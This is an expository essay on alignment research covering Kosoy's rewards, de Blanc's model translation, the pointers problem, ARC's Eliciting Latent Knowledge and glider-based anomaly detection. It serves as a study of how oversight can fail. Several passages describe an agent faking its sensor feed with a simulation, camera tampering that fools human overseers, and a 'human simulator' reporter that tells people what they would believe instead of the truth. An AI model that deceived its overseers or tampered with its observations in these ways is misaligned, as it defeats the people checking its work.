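The reward must also treat mixtures of states like lotteries. Suppose a box with a diamond in it is worth 1 and an empty box is worth 0. A third box is empty, but as it opens, a mechanism tosses a coin and drops in a diamond if the coin lands heads. If nothing else reveals the mechanism, no experiment can distinguish this box from one that was equally likely to have been full or empty all along. The third box must therefore be worth 1/2, even though it contains no diamond before someone opens it.

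Kosoy proves that for every reward of this kind, there is an experiment whose average result equals the reward of the state in which the experiment began. The agent doesn't have to keep running the experiment. In one of her examples, a machine that values paperclips operates levers on a closed box. It can check its work by opening a shutter, but this also sets off machinery inside that ruins the paperclips. The machine should therefore open the shutter a few times to learn what the levers do and then keep it closed.

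She also proves that under further conditions, a sufficiently patient agent does almost as well on average as one that knew its environment from the start. One condition is that every mistake is reversible. Another is that the agent can see which state it is in, though it may not know that state's reward. For example, a robot that sorts balls by weight might see at once which balls are gold and which are silver, but need an experiment to find out which metal is heavier.

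These rewards can't represent what happens after the agent's death. If a destroyed agent receives the same empty percept forever, every future after its death is the same instrumental state and has the same reward. A robot bodyguard would have no reason to prefer a future in which its sacrifice saves its client to one in which it doesn't. Kosoy could allow different rewards for these futures, but she would lose the guarantee that the agent can learn. She suggests that an agent could rely on an adviser in such cases, but leaves the proof for later work. In her later theory with Appel, the agent values only computations, not physical states.

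Satisfying the condition has a drawback even for an agent that survives, because a goal that gives equivalent states equal value also gives a perfect deception the same value as success. Suppose the diamond machine could permanently replace its camera feed with a simulation that responded to all its actions exactly as a world full of diamonds would. Its percepts would then have the same probabilities as in that world, so it would be in the same instrumental state and get the same reward. The simulation would have to pass every test the machine could run, which is much harder than putting up a photograph, but the machine would still have a reason to try. Kosoy also considers rewards that depend on the agent's past actions and percepts. Such a reward could penalize replacing the feed, but only if the designers knew which histories included a replacement.

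### A longer corridor

De Blanc's method takes a goal that someone has defined in an old model and translates it into a new one. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. For each action, a matrix T gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a matrix A gives the probability of each percept in each state, so T is the physics and A is the bridge rule. The method looks for a matrix φ that translates each state of the new model into probabilities for the states of the old one, and a matrix φ⁻¹ that translates in the other direction. De Blanc uses this notation even though φ⁻¹ may not be an exact inverse. If 0 stands for the old model and 1 for the new one, he wants

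T₁ ≈ φ⁻¹T₀φ and A₁ ≈ A₀φ,

and the same with the two models exchanged. Translating a state into the old model, applying the old law and translating back should give nearly the same result as applying the new law. The old bridge rule should also predict the right percepts for the translated states. A program starts with random values for both matrices and adjusts them step by step to reduce the total mismatch.

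In de Blanc's test, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can move left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The program found several ways to translate between the old model and the new one, and the table shows the best of ten runs. De Blanc applied this translation to an agent that wants to stand at the right end. The last row shows the same translation applied to a different goal.

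| Position in the new corridor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching position in the old one | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally | 3 | 4 |
| Value if the goal was the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value if the goal was position 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The right end was an easy goal to translate because it has its own percept in both models, so the agent could have expressed the same goal without mentioning positions. For the other goal, standing in the middle of the new corridor is worth half as much as standing at position 2, and it isn't obvious that someone who wanted the agent at position 2 would agree.

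When two models have exactly the same structure, de Blanc requires the translation to match them state for state. This gives an odd result for Cai, whose Hypothesis A and amended Hypothesis B both settle into a cycle of two states. Suppose the goal, stated in terms of A, is a white upper left corner. The corner is white in both of A's states, so both have the value 1. The translation then also gives both of B's states the value 1, although the corner is grey in one of them. An agent that switched from A to B would therefore be satisfied with a grey corner.

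The method may also find two translations that both have a mismatch of zero. For example, a finite version of the heated fluid might be able to circulate in either direction, with a sensor that gives the same readings both ways. One translation would keep the direction and the other would reverse it, so a goal of making the fluid turn clockwise could become a goal of making it turn anticlockwise.

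Kosoy saw no reason why de Blanc's translation should produce rewards that meet her requirements. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and too slow for large models, and hoped it would lead others to work on the problem. He also assumed that the agent's set of possible percepts never changes, and left open what to do when someone replaces its sensors.

### The diamond in the vault

People's goals are defined in terms of their own models of the world, so a machine meant to carry out those goals has to connect them to its own model. John Wentworth calls the difficulty of doing this the pointers problem. In *The Pointers Problem*, he imagines an AI that tries to learn what he wants by showing him pictures of possible worlds and asking him to rank them. If one world contains a genocide in a remote country and the pictures don't draw his attention to it, he will rank that world about the same as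 one without the genocide, although he would much prefer the one without. His preferences are about the world itself, which he represents with latent variables in his own model, not about the pictures. *the pointers problem distilled* adds that people also care about things they can't get data on, such as another person's inner experience of happiness.

Rankings like these could therefore teach a machine to produce worlds that merely look good. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, studies how to prevent this by getting the machine to report what it has learned about the world. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a vault that contains a diamond, a camera and many devices for stopping thieves. A network called the predictor takes the video so far and a plan for operating the devices, and predicts what the camera will show. People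 watch the predicted videos and choose a plan. Some plans would let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, yet the video would look fine. The predictor may need to represent the tampering to predict the video, but the people see only the video.

The researchers therefore want to train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They can train it only on cases where people know the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would pass this training equally well:

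- The direct translator finds the part of the predictor's state that represents the diamond and answers according to that.
- The human simulator takes only the video and the plan from the predictor, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer.

The two differ when a plan fools the camera so well that no person would notice. The direct translator then answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

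More training cases help only if people can label them correctly. Other AI systems could help people understand more cases, but Christiano and colleagues point out that the most accurate model might have no variables for familiar things such as diamonds and robbers. Even people who adopted that model wouldn't know how to use it to answer questions about the diamond.

The researchers also looked for a penalty that would favour the direct translator when both reporters fit the training data. They found a possible counterexample to each penalty they tried.

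| What the training penalizes | Why the direct translator might win | How a bad reporter might win instead |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It needs only a definition of each human concept, not a whole model of human reasoning | In a large enough predictor, the definitions take more space than the human model |
| Computing time | It can reuse the predictor's work | Human reasoning may be quick enough to simulate |
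| Use of the predictor's later results | The predictor works out what happens to the diamond before it works out the video | What people will believe may be settled before what actually happens |
| Working with many different predictors | A translation fits only one predictor, while a human simulator needs only the video | A simulator could recognize its own predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |
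| Inconsistent answers across cases | True answers fit together | A reporter could learn to give answers that look consistent |
| Answers that don't vary with the predictor's state | It reads that state directly | A reporter could use the state as a random seed to choose among stories that fit the video |

The last row comes from ARC's *ELK prize results*. These counterexamples show only that the penalties could fail. Christiano and colleagues thought that penalties on computing time and inconsistency might still work with the right training data.

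The complexity penalty fails for the same reason as a length penalty on bridge rules. A reporter is a kind of bridge rule that maps the machine's latent states to the answers a person would give. Suppose the human simulator takes a million bits to write. If the predictor is small and represents whole objects, the direct translator might take only 10,000 bits, so the penalty would favour it. But translating from a predictor that represents quantum fields might take five million bits, and the penalty would then favour the human simulator.

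Putnam's argument about reference applies here too. A flexible enough reporter can find some interpretation of the predictor's state that makes all the training answers true, without using the part that represents the diamond. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about natural latents might guarantee that the predictor's state determines whether the diamond is there, but it wouldn't identify which part of the state represents it.

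Even a perfect direct translator reports only what the predictor's model contains. If an equivalent model has the diamond somewhere else, the report depends on which of the two models training happened to produce. This is less of a worry in the vault, because someone can usually open the door and check.

### Two sensors and a glider

ARC later tried to identify hidden things by the patterns they cause in the percepts. Its *Finding gliders in the game of life* illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that follow simple rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. In the example, scientists who know nothing about the grid or its rules have two sensors, A and B, each of which reports whether one cell is alive. The sensors are 25 cells apart on a diagonal, so a glider takes 100 steps to get from A to B.

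Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. If they fired independently, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps. The scientists observe this on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often, and suspect that something travels between the sensors. They call it a glider and train a model to predict the readings. Suppose the model fills a grid at random with 10% live cells, applies the rules of the game and outputs what the sensors would report.

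ARC proposes looking for the reason the model produces so many of these pairs. Treating every cell as independent can't explain them. A better explanation is that the five cells of a glider sometimes appear by chance and nothing blocks the glider's path. ARC roughly estimates that this happens on 0.004% of steps, which is much closer to the observed figure. For any new pair of firings, we can then check in the model whether a glider appeared and had a clear path. If not, the pair has another explanation, such as a coincidence or a trick. Similarly, the camera normally shows a diamond because the diamond is there. If the prediction that the camera will show a diamond has some other explanation, that would be a sign of tampering.

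One difficulty ARC describes is that another pattern might occasionally make both sensors fire in the same way, so the scientists must decide how much of the correlation an explanation has to cover. The check might also reject real gliders with unusual origins, such as those from a glider gun, a pattern that emits one glider after another. To accept these, ARC would look for the latest common cause of both firings and ignore how that cause arose, but it was not sure this would work.

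The example also assumes that the model contains a grid. In a much simpler model, A and B could fire at random at the right rates, with an added rule that one in ten of A's firings makes B fire 100 steps later. This gives the right number of pairs, because 10% of 0.1% is 0.01%. Here the rule itself explains the correlation, and there are no five cells to find. The scientists could reject the simpler model if the readings had further patterns that it missed. If it fitted everything they could ever observe, they couldn't use their percepts to choose between a world with gliders and one without them.

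### Two notations for one world?

One response is that equivalent hypotheses, which no percept could ever distinguish, may describe the same world in two notations, as miles and kilometres describe the same distance. Making 10 diamonds under one hypothesis would then be the same event as destroying 30 under the other, and a machine that hesitated over the furnace would be mistaking a difference in wording for a difference in outcome. De Blanc's rule for models with the same structure fits this view, and so does Kosoy's refusal to let an agent care about the Flying Spaghetti Monster.

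The response is convincing when the hypotheses differ only by a swap of labels, such as black for white. It may also work for Poincaré's two geometries, as he believed. In these cases, a goal that changes with the notation is badly stated, and the designers should restate it, for example in terms of the number of atoms instead of volume.

It is less convincing for Cai's corner, because Hypothesis A and the amended Hypothesis B are equivalent only for Cai. A second reasoner that could see the corner would have different percepts under each, so the hypotheses can't be two notations for one world. The same is true of the city after the robot's sensors are gone, because the people who live there will see whether it burns.

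We could call hypotheses equivalent only if they agree on the percepts of every possible observer. Protecting the city and keeping the corner white would then pass the condition. But passing it would no longer protect the machine from its prior, because the machine still receives only its own percepts. It would also need bridge rules for the other observers and would have to learn about their percepts from its own. The change also wouldn't help resolve a disagreement about whether a creature feels pain if the only percept that could settle it is the creature's own.

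Another response is that people are in the same position. They write wills, though they will never see what happens to the money, and they care about other people's feelings, which they can't observe directly. Their decisions depend on beliefs they can't fully test, and few people think this makes the decisions irrational. The same should be true of a machine. If it had the same prior as its designers, it would make the same choices about unobserved things as they would, given the same evidence and goals.

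But the designers don't know that the machine shares their prior. Its prior may come from the length of programs in some language, and in the furnace example a single bit reversed the decision. If the machine has false beliefs about things it can observe, its predictions will eventually fail and someone may notice, but no failed prediction will reveal that it believes the wrong one of two equivalent hypotheses. To find out what it believes about the sealed chamber, the designers would have to read its model, which would require something like ARC's direct translator.
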